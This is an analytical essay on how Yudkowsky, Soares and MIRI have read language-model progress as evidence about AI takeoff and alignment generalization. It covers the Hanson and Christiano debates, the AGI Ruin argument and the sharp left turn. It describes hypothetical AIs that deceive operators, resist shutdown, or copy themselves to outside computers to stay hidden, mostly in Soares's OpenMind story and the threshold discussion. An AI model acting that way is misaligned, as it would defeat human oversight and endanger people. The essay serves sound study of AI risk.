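# How Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI have read language-model progress as evidence on AI takeoff

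## What Yudkowsky claimed about takeoff before the large language models

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Researchers disagree about how long it will take, whether capability will follow its earlier trend or jump above it, and whether people will control the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, is the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff will be very fast. In 2000 he co-founded a non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and later its president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities that matter.

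Yudkowsky formed his view of takeoff well before large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and do tasks. LLMs then improved over several years in public view. Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on what he had claimed beforehand, and he had made several claims that are easy to confuse.

### Three claims that can come apart

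The speed claim is that takeoff will last somewhere between days and a few years. The discontinuity claim is that capability will jump well above the trend that earlier systems set. The generalization claim is that once an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, its alignment (pursuing what its makers intend) will not extend with them.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in two years, followed a curve that forecasters had drawn a decade earlier, and served its makers throughout, only the speed claim would be true. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,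 and AI that can do all of them.

Only the discontinuity claim would be true if a new design put one laboratory ten years ahead of trend in a single release, but progress then returned to its old pace, superintelligence was still forty years away, and AI stayed aligned. Only the generalization claim would be true if AI improved on trend for fifty years and then, in situations very different from its training, competently pursued goals that nobody had intended.

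### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's early case rested mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of making better AI. Human scientists improve their instruments and theories, but their brains stay much the same. If an AI could redesign itself, each improvement would make it better at designing the next. Yudkowsky called this burst of progress "foom", and in December 2008 he put its time scale at weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

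Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. As Alexander summarizes his view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), many people would invent many technologies over decades or centuries, and each technology would be a starting point for others.

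Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about where competence comes from. By Yudkowsky's account in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Hanson doubted that "architecture", the general design of a mind, matters much compared with accumulated domain knowledge and the special-purpose components that specialized companies would build. If Hanson was right, a single project could not outpace the rest of the world, because it would have to reproduce most of what the world knows. Yudkowsky cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a case where a change in design had mattered a great deal. Hanson attributed that gap to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate culture.

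Hanson drew his evidence from the economics of innovation. He wrote in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation can sometimes matter enormously to a product, but that such innovations are rare and most value comes from many small gains made in detailed practice. Both men argued by analogy, and no AI system of 2008 was general enough to bear much on the question. The debate did not settle what would show either of them that he was wrong.

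### Returns on reinvested cognition

Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more quantitative in a technical report for MIRI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. The open question is the rate of return, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it works on improving its own thinking.

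The report called for researchers to formalize such return curves, so that each side could state which ones it took history to rule out. The simplest curve that captures the idea, given here as an illustration and not as Yudkowsky's own formula, is

dI/dt = a · I^r

where I is the system's ability at AI research, t is time, a is a positive constant and r measures the returns on reinvestment. Each doubling of I then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the doubling before it. With r = 1 the doubling time never changes and growth is exponential. With r = ½ each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress goes on but keeps slowing in proportional terms. With r = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last: if the first takes six months, the next takes three, and the whole infinite series fits inside a year. Real systems would hit limits of hardware or data before then, but they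 might hit them at a level far above the human one.

Yudkowsky thought the relevant evidence was historical, including the evolution of human ancestors and the record of chess programs. He later described his method as taking an observation and asking what lower bound it put on the curve. This was better than arguing by analogy, though r was hard to estimate for an activity that no machine had yet performed.

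The equation gives a smooth curve for every value of r, so steep returns support the speed claim but not the discontinuity claim. Growth can look like a jump only to an outside observer. With a constant h added for the work of human researchers, the equation becomes dI/dt = h + a · I^r, and for a long time h accounts for nearly all of the visible trend. Anyone who extrapolates that trend will fail to predict the growth that follows once a · I^r overtakes h.

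### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its predecessors had used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, trained without human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It needed only four of Google's specialized chips to play.

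Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side against Hanson. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of asset that was supposed to slow a newcomer down, and got a stronger player. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead without buying components from a market of specialists. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being too strong for any human to compete with.

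Most of the 2008 argument was about self-improvement, however, and AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and drew a stronger conclusion, that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get something resembling foom. He also reported losing money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. That surprise can reasonably be counted against Hanson, but it shows only that a better design can transform performance in one game. The returns on self-improvement are about as unknown as before.

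Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, where a program can generate all its own experience, and that AlphaGo was plainly not a general AI. Hanson pressed this point in his reply. He said that he had never denied that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's, and that rapid progress in narrow domains was familiar. He asked whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

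In 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, estimated how far Go programs had jumped ahead of their trend. He used Elo points, the standard rating for players of such games. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. AlphaGo Zero was some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, Christiano put it at about ten years ahead of the trend. He was sceptical of jumps in AI progress but accepted that this was a large one. He attributed it to how little anyone had invested in Go before a big laboratory took it up, and he did not expect general AI to be neglected in that way.

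### The 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) had already argued for a gradual path and offered a test for it. Takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against 3 or 4% in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts, a research group, presents this test alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

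*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output triples every year and is simply added to human output. In the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times that amount, total output doubles. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced almost nothing, so with a little ordinary human growth, total output also doubles over those four years. The example barely meets Christiano's condition, even though AI goes from almost nothing to most of the economy in about five years. His definition therefore contradicts the discontinuity claim far more firmly than it contradicts the speed claim.

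The case for continuity has two premises: a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. It concludes that somebody will build the worse version first and profit from it. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that could "foom" in a month would come years before one that could do it in a day. He expected AI to speed up research gradually, with the doubling time of AI output falling from a year to six months and then to three months as AI took over the work. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to continuity in the history of technology.

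In September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through the essay on the chat platform Discord, then argued with Christiano there over several days. They published the logs that November. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the second premise, arguing that a precursor may have 95% of the technology but far less than 10% of the effect. For example, an atomic pile just short of criticality existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced almost no power. Similarly, in the year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had carried a tenth as many transactions.

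He used the same nuclear comparison for self-improvement, and he was right about the nuclear arithmetic. If each neutron triggers on average 0.999 others, then after 10,000 generations the reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size. At 1.001 it has grown about 22,000-fold, so a tiny, continuous change in design can turn a dud into an explosion. The comparison doesn't show whether AI research has such a threshold, or how quickly developers would cross it. Christiano also expected a crossover, when AI would contribute as much to progress as people do. He thought AI would pass it at roughly the speed of progress at the time, which meant about a year per doubling rather than weeks.

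Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure of takeoff. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI strong enough to bypass human institutions abruptly ended the world. This makes his forecast hard to check, because an uneventful economy is equally consistent with the catastrophe being near and with it never coming.

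Yudkowsky counted GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as a success for his side of the argument with Hanson. A single system had shown more generality than Hanson's view allowed, and many abilities had seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he rated it low as a step towards dangerous AI. He thought it had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", was less deeply general than a chimpanzee, and lacked a core that he did not expect scaling alone to supply. He predicted that a major architectural innovation would come before dangerous AI. Christiano did not think a core was missing, and expected GPT-3's successors to improve smoothly to human level, mostly through more scale and modest adjustments.

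This is a real disagreement about LLMs that predates most of the evidence, and it is more useful than the dispute over whether GPT-3 counted as a jump. But it is imprecise, because it depends on which changes to the design count as large. When Christiano listed possible changes, Yudkowsky classed several as large, and Christiano observed that by this standard large changes were already arriving more than once a year.

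The two then tried to find something to bet on. Christiano said he would extrapolate trends nearly everywhere and invited Yudkowsky to name any quantity. Yudkowsky replied that he would usually extrapolate too over the next few years, but he objected to treating trends as laws. He argued that after any surprise, somebody can find a graph on which it looks predictable, and he did not recall people in the field predicting AlphaGo's victories a year ahead. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected the growth of computing power well but, as Yudkowsky read it, used that projection to derive a badly wrong date for human-level AI. Christiano read the book as pointing to about 2030. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which.

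Christiano found this unfair, with some justice. Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano, yet he would not commit to forecasts that could test the two methods against each other. If both methods gave the same predictions until the end, neither would have the better record. The exchange did produce some ways to tell the two views apart. Yudkowsky predicted that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking. He said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI should start to move an observer towards Christiano's view, and that spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano said that sharp breaks in the relation between model size and performance would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. They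 later added forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on speed than the tone of their discussion suggests. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who joined the discussion, recalled Yudkowsky saying that the passage from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours in the middle of a foom, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She pointed out that Christiano also expected it to take roughly a couple of years. Yudkowsky did not dispute her account of his view. He was also willing to suppose that general AI would come from a crowded, well-funded industry through many small improvements. He thought this less likely than a strange prototype from outside the mainstream, and he expected everyone to die either way.

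## The 2022 argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Two texts from 2022 are the main statement of the argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Yudkowsky published the first, *AGI Ruin*, some months after the exchange with Christiano appeared. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone, and MIRI hosts an edited version. Most of the list concerns alignment, and little of it concerns how fast AI will improve. Soares expanded on one part of it in a post on the "sharp left turn", his term for the moment when an AI's capabilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment does not.

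### Training in safe conditions for dangerous ones

The argument starts from what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try (item 3), the first time anyone runs an AI that will kill everyone if it is misaligned. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody will survive to learn from a failure at that level. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the danger comes from having no second try, and that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

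Developers also can't train alignment by letting a dangerous AI act, checking whether it killed or deceived them, and penalizing it if it did (item 10). They have to train in safe conditions and hope the alignment holds in dangerous ones. Capabilities must also carry over from safer tasks to dangerous ones (item 11), because a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. This step depends on Yudkowsky's belief that an AI must perform some enormous feat to stop less careful developers from building an unaligned AI soon afterwards. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that AI would probably carry out such projects as part of large collaborations, by combining skills learned on smaller tasks that give quick feedback. If so, no AI has to go from toy problems to nanotechnology in one step.

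Yudkowsky expects the dangerous conditions to differ from the safe ones in important ways. Greater intelligence opens up new options and ways of thinking, so a problem that developers suppressed in a weaker system may come back (item 12). He also expects that many problems will not appear in weaker systems at all (item 13). His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If, knowing nothing else, we guess that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which such problems appear, about half of them will appear only after it does. Some problems may be impossible to observe safely (item 14), because an AI has no real option of overpowering humanity until it is strong enough to do so. Developers can train against a toy version of that situation, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce local patches that would break in a superintelligence.

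The "half" in item 13 is based on an assumption of ignorance rather than an observation. Christiano thought the item was misleading for another reason. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance and move on to the later problems if they solve it, while those problems won't affect the outcome if they don't. He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that researchers can learn nothing from earlier experiments. *AGI Ruin* does allow for such experiments, so the disagreement is over how much of what researchers learn from them will still apply on the critical try.

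Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every item on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Item 14 was among those they agreed with most, but they disagreed with each other about item 13. One asked why developers would rely on generalization when they could train for what they want under the dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky would answer with item 3, because that kind of training only works if people survive the mistakes.

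### Why reality corrects beliefs but not goals

In items 21 and 22 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". Both have to hold up in new conditions, but he expects capabilities to do better because the world corrects false beliefs. An AI with a false belief will make wrong predictions, and training or experience will push it towards the truth. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, so very different kinds of training all push in the same direction. Since there is no such answer for goals, an AI can behave exactly as its developers want in every case they test and still have a goal that makes it behave differently in other cases, and nothing in the world will show that the goal is wrong.

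*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives two examples. In the first, a model has learned a false rule that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. When it applies the rule to a real task, its code fails or its simulated bridge behaves wrongly, so it can find the mistake and drop the rule. In the second, training meant to make a model nice also accidentally rewarded flattery, and the model came to value making people dependent on it. The model may notice this, but whether it changes will depend on what it already values.

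The essay adds that many kinds of training can improve general ability. A developer who meant to train a model on weather data but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. A similar mistake in alignment training can leave the model with the wrong goal, and later tasks won't necessarily correct it.

In item 22 Yudkowsky claims that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why brains that evolved on the savannah could plan a Moon landing, and that alignment has no such core. The DeepMind team was divided on both items, and one member suggested that "help this agent" looks like a fairly simple core for alignment. Christiano partly agreed with Yudkowsky, saying that an AI will learn a good model of its environment more robustly than a habit such as being nice.

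However, the contrast between beliefs and goals explains only why a wrong goal would stay wrong, not why it would be wrong in the first place or why it would change as the AI became more capable. If training had instilled the right goal, that goal would also stay the same without outside pressure. To explain why the goal would be wrong, Yudkowsky relies on item 16, the claim that training hard on an exact objective does not produce a mind that pursues that objective. His main evidence is human evolution.

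A later review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, proposes a mechanism. Early in training, a neural network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. Training then favours a more coherent agent, because coherent agents score better, but it does not favour one that keeps the earlier goals. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well, so this is best read as a testable hypothesis about training.

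### Which items need fast gains

Yudkowsky discusses speed in item 15, where he writes that fast capability gains "seem likely" and "may" break many of the conditions for alignment at the same time. This is milder than his language elsewhere on the list. He also uses "fast" in an unusual sense, to describe gains that outrun the process that shaped the mind, leaving that process no time to correct the result. His example is the rise of modern humans, which he puts at about 50,000 years. Contraception and most other technology arrived in the last part of that period, very quickly compared with natural selection. Progress could be perfectly smooth and still be fast in this sense. One of the DeepMind researchers made the same point, that "fast need not imply discontinuous".

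Items 3, 11, 14, 21 and 22 don't depend on fast gains. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could kill everyone, and feedback from reality will correct its beliefs more than its goals. Items 10 and 12 do depend on speed, because Yudkowsky describes the shift from safe to dangerous conditions as "big" and "drastic". Christiano objected that developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases, so no single step has to be large. One of the DeepMind researchers mostly disagreed with item 12, arguing that it relies on the sharp left turn, which that researcher thought unlikely. Item 13 depends partly on speed. Slow progress wouldn't make late problems appear earlier, but it would tend to bring them one at a time, with a chance to study each.

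Gradual training doesn't fully resolve the worry, because at some point an AI gains the power to take over, and developers will have no examples from beyond that point to train on. But if the step past that point is small, what they learned just before it is much more likely to apply.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expected that some team would eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without being trained specifically for the tasks it does best. He thought this AI could then threaten the world more or less alone. He also wrote that, as its capabilities generalized, its alignment would turn out to be shallow.

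Soares explained this by comparing general competence to an attractor, a low point towards which things roll from many starting places. Many training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, so an AI trained hard enough on any of them will tend towards general competence. This attractor doesn't determine what the AI is trying to achieve. In the same way, route-planning software uses one method to find the shortest way to any destination, and improving the method doesn't change which destination the user typed in. Soares saw no similarly strong attractor that would pull an AI's objectives towards the ones people prefer.

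He also claimed that growing competence would work against whatever developers had done to make an AI accept shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI stays switched on. This is stronger than his first claim, which was only that nothing pulls an AI towards alignment. It implies a pressure against obedience in particular, which would affect even an AI whose goals were only slightly wrong.

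Soares illustrated both claims with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its staff train AIs in video games and simulations, and find it easy to get them to pursue objectives described in English. They train the AIs to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas, which the AIs handle as well as any other question. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It had been trained not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training generalizes well because it taught the AI to think clearly. The training to accept shutdown fails, and the AI starts to deceive its operators when that is useful. The story makes Soares's prediction clear but adds no evidence for it, because he stipulated the ending.

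He also said that he meant something like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack, and not recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement could be one way to take the turn, but humans far surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. This differs greatly from the 2008 case for foom, though it fits what Yudkowsky had concluded from AlphaGo Zero.

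In a follow-up on other people's research plans, Soares answered an objection that he attributed, perhaps imperfectly, to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The objection was that each training update on a good objective teaches an AI a little about both how to achieve things and what to achieve, so enough training on a perfect objective should make the AI both capable and aligned. Soares replied that this assumes all capability gains come from training. He expected many to come from elsewhere, much as modern human abilities are stored in culture and textbooks rather than in genes. An AI could make those gains by building on its own thinking, without becoming more aligned. Developers might also struggle to train away the resulting misbehaviour, because their training had not produced the abilities behind it.

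This reply makes the argument depend on how AIs gain their abilities, which people can investigate. If nearly all of an AI's ability comes from training that its developers control, they can shape its goals at every step, and the attractor is much less worrying. Hebbar's objection is much weaker if AIs come to accumulate knowledge and methods on their own.

### What Soares said would count as evidence

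Soares foresaw the complaint that his view was unfalsifiable. In notes to the 2022 post, he wrote that a language model's ability to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions was little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. He expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, which would give people a false sense of security. He said he was stating this in advance partly so that he could point back to it when people later asked him to change his mind.

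This reasoning is legitimate. Evidence shifts the odds between two views according to how likely it was under each view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soares gave good moral answers a 95% chance and his opponents gave them 99%. Good answers would then barely change the odds on his view, multiplying them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Bad answers would have multiplied them by 0.05/0.01, or five.

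But the same reasoning limits what Soares can conclude from early failures. Misbehaviour in today's models supports the sharp left turn only to the extent that the theory made it more likely beforehand, and in the OpenMind story the systems behave well until the turn. Someone who discounts early good behaviour because the story predicts it can't also count early bad behaviour as much evidence for the theory.

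Soares said he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He called these thresholds "ephemeral" and hoped he would know them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him outright, but too late to be of use. He admitted it was inconvenient that, under his model, people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected had already appeared.

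The view is therefore falsifiable in principle but very hard to falsify in practice. Of the observations on the list, only the one about thresholds could come from building AI and still come in time, and Soares did not say what the thresholds were. He could respond to any aligned AI short of superintelligence by saying, perhaps correctly, that the threshold was higher. So a critic reading the post in 2022 could not have named a result that would oblige him to give up the claim.

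### Evolution as the one precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares both rely heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only for inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means success at passing on genes, including through relatives. It gave them hunger, a sex drive and other instincts that served this end in their ancestral environment. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms. Yudkowsky calls this the only case anyone has observed of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. Soares uses it to argue both that alignment fails to carry over and that capability can take off sharply, since machines built by humans far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

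Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that humans advanced so quickly for reasons specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only small changes in the population's genes remain. In Pope's account, humans advanced faster because culture let them pass on some of what each generation had learned. He estimated that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

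AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of creating millions of learners and erasing what each has learned. Pope concluded that AI has no comparable store of unused progress to release. He thought fast takeoff was still possible, through AIs doing AI research or collecting their own training data, but he expected most alignment techniques to keep working if it happened. He listed eight such techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. This prediction is testable, but the advances he listed were small compared with the ones Soares had in mind.

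Pope also rejected the other half of the analogy, that evolution trained modern humans in one environment and then released them into another. He argued that each person learns afresh from the surroundings they grow up in, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. Christiano preferred to compare AI training with animal breeding. He thought that if people had carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, humans would probably remain so across the range of current human behaviour, and these traits might fail only at abilities far beyond present ones.

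Pope and Soares both say that the decisive gains in the human leap accumulated in culture, outside the genes, but they disagree about whether AI will have an equivalent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, addressed this question in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to teach detailed lessons, and he preferred to compare AI training with how a person learns within one lifetime. But he thought Pope had explained only part of human progress. People generate and share ideas, but they also select the ones that make sense and build on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data.

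Byrnes therefore replaced evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce successfully. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She checks that her design works in the Africa of that time, then leaves and comes back today. Human brains are much the same as before, but people now have ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, and even take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They changed their own circumstances by discovering things, without anyone upgrading them from outside, and their drives led to results that Ev had not foreseen.

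The repair answers Pope's point about wasted learning, since Ev's humans keep discovering things long after culture began, but it also weakens the conclusion. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that evolution has done rather well, since humans are numerous and most still want children. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional and could have had any of several exact aims, so the story shows that she would be surprised but not whether she would be pleased. Surprise is bad enough for an AI developer, but it is a weaker claim than Soares's prediction that alignment will fail by default.

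Byrnes was also less committed to a sudden transition, and would bet on one more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. He was more specific than Soares about what to look for, which was an AI that can generate ideas, judge them in any field, and accumulate the good ones without limit. In early 2025 he judged that no public model did this to a significant degree, so he held that the behaviour of such models could not settle the dispute. AI has since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. That alone would not meet his test, because software can check a formal proof, and he wanted to see good judgment in fields like economics and philosophy, where software can't check the answers.

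### The case that alignment generalizes further

Some researchers think the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes this thesis to Pope and to Beren Millidge, who defended it in 2024, and illustrates it by saying that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. The argument is that people generally find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover things nobody can yet do, and an AI in doubt can ask or act cautiously.

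Language models make this more plausible than it would have been in 2008. One reader told Byrnes that the models learn from case law, philosophy and millions of personal anecdotes, a far more detailed specification than Ev's crude drives. Another argued that concepts generalize better than sensations. Evolution had to build human drives from simple signals such as sweetness, which ice cream also provides. If developers can tie an AI's goals to a concept such as human flourishing, those goals should hold up better in new circumstances.

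Yudkowsky and Soares can grant nearly all of this, because they do not deny that a capable AI will understand what people want. They doubt whether it will be motivated by what it understands, since humans understand genetic fitness without being motivated to maximize it. Byrnes describes the disagreement similarly. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful will apply it in a wide range of situations, while pessimists ask whether the motivation would stay robust as the AI kept changing its own ideas and options. Byrnes leans towards the pessimists, but he concedes that supervision makes a large difference, because developers can watch their systems as they run, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years.

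Experiments on present models are only indirect evidence about this argument. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents meant to influence how aligned it would be. The documents affected results on tests close to the training material, but on more realistic tests of chat and agentic work, "aligned" and "misaligned" documents led to much the same scores. This counts against the hope that alignment generalizes easily from whatever text a model reads. It is weak support for Soares, however, because the effect of the "misaligned" documents weakened too, and the experiment did not examine what happens to a model's goals as its capabilities grow.

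## What Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI have said about language models since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT brought LLMs to a mass audience. Yudkowsky had doubted in 2021 that scaling alone would turn LLMs into a dangerous general intelligence. He gave several long interviews in the spring of 2023, and in two of them he said that the technology had gone further than he expected.

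### What GPT-4 changed for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023 that GPT-4 had got further than he thought anyone would get by stacking more layers of the transformer, the neural-network design behind LLMs. He said OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built GPT-4, so something besides extra layers might explain the result. Either way, he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end the world. He said much the same on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April. He didn't know what GPT-5 would be like, but he thought it more likely than not that the world would survive it.

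Yudkowsky had already made a smaller concession in late 2021, in a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo that the two later published. Ngo asked whether GPT-3's abilities favoured Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for a position close to Christiano's.

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's Asterisk review of the 2025 book, charges that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot update their priors. Yudkowsky's change of mind here was real and weakens that charge, but it concerned only how far one method of building AI could go. In 2021 Yudkowsky had expected a major architectural innovation to come before dangerous AI, while Christiano had expected most of the progress to come from scale. GPT-4 moved Yudkowsky towards Christiano's view on this point.

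The concession made Yudkowsky more worried, because dangerous AI could arrive sooner if LLMs need fewer new ideas than he had thought. It did not make him expect a gentler takeoff. It does affect the discontinuity claim indirectly, because a new design is one thing that could put an AI far above trend, and AlphaGo Zero was his best example of that. If developers can reach dangerous AI by enlarging a design they already have, a jump would have to come from something else, such as self-improvement or a threshold past which a little more ability lets an AI do much more.

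Patel worried that campaigners would seem to be raising a false alarm if they called for a halt while the systems were still harmless. Yudkowsky agreed that the systems of the time were not dangerous and said nobody was claiming they were. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and did not end the world. Yudkowsky had thought it probably would not, so this is little evidence for or against his view.

In a short essay that spring, Yudkowsky also argued against the idea that LLMs would level off at human ability because they learn from human writing. He pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Scientists writing a paper copy down the result of their experiment, but a model that predicts the results section well has to work out what the experiment would show. This is a good argument that the training task has no ceiling at the human level, but it leaves open how much of the task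 a model will learn, and how fast.

### Thresholds that nobody notices

Yudkowsky made his best-known public statement in TIME on 29 March 2023, in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the letter asked for too little. His main concern was what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He wrote that the key thresholds "may not be obvious", that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen at what point, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

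This idea of a threshold is different from a jump above trend. Suppose that an AI's scores on every test rise by the same amount each year, and that at some point it becomes able to copy itself to outside computers and stay hidden. Its situation would change drastically without any change in the trend of its scores. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Christiano with the example of the atomic pile just short of criticality. The smooth progress that LLMs had shown therefore can't count against this form of the claim. This also makes the claim hard to test, because its proponents say that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

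Much of the article's argument would hold even if takeoff were slow. Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and estimated that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, even a ten-year takeoff would leave too little time. He also called for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years as algorithms became more efficient. That proposal assumes that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls fairly steadily.

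When Yudkowsky did write about speed, he mostly meant how fast the catastrophe would unfold. He compared a hostile superintelligence to an alien civilization thinking at millions of times human speed, and expected everyone to die shortly after somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI. This leaves open how long developers would take to get from human-level AI to one that powerful.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, was more explicit in a list of his basic reasons for expecting disaster, published in April 2023. He wrote that once people can build general AI, it will probably vastly outperform human intelligence, either immediately or very quickly. He meant AI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can, a standard he chose partly to avoid arguing over whether GPT-4 already counted as general. "Very quickly" is the speed claim, while "immediately" comes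 close to the discontinuity claim, since the first AI to reach the human level would already be far past it. Bensinger did not choose between them, and because his standard for general AI was above GPT-4's abilities, nothing LLMs had done by then could contradict either.

### The change of strategy in 2024

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was giving policy and public communication priority over research, though research would continue. MIRI (2025) later told donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical work on building AI smarter than humans without catastrophe. Its new first aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI, and its communication would serve that aim. One staff member added a dissent, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that technical arguments would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies.

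Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had reacted to warnings better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

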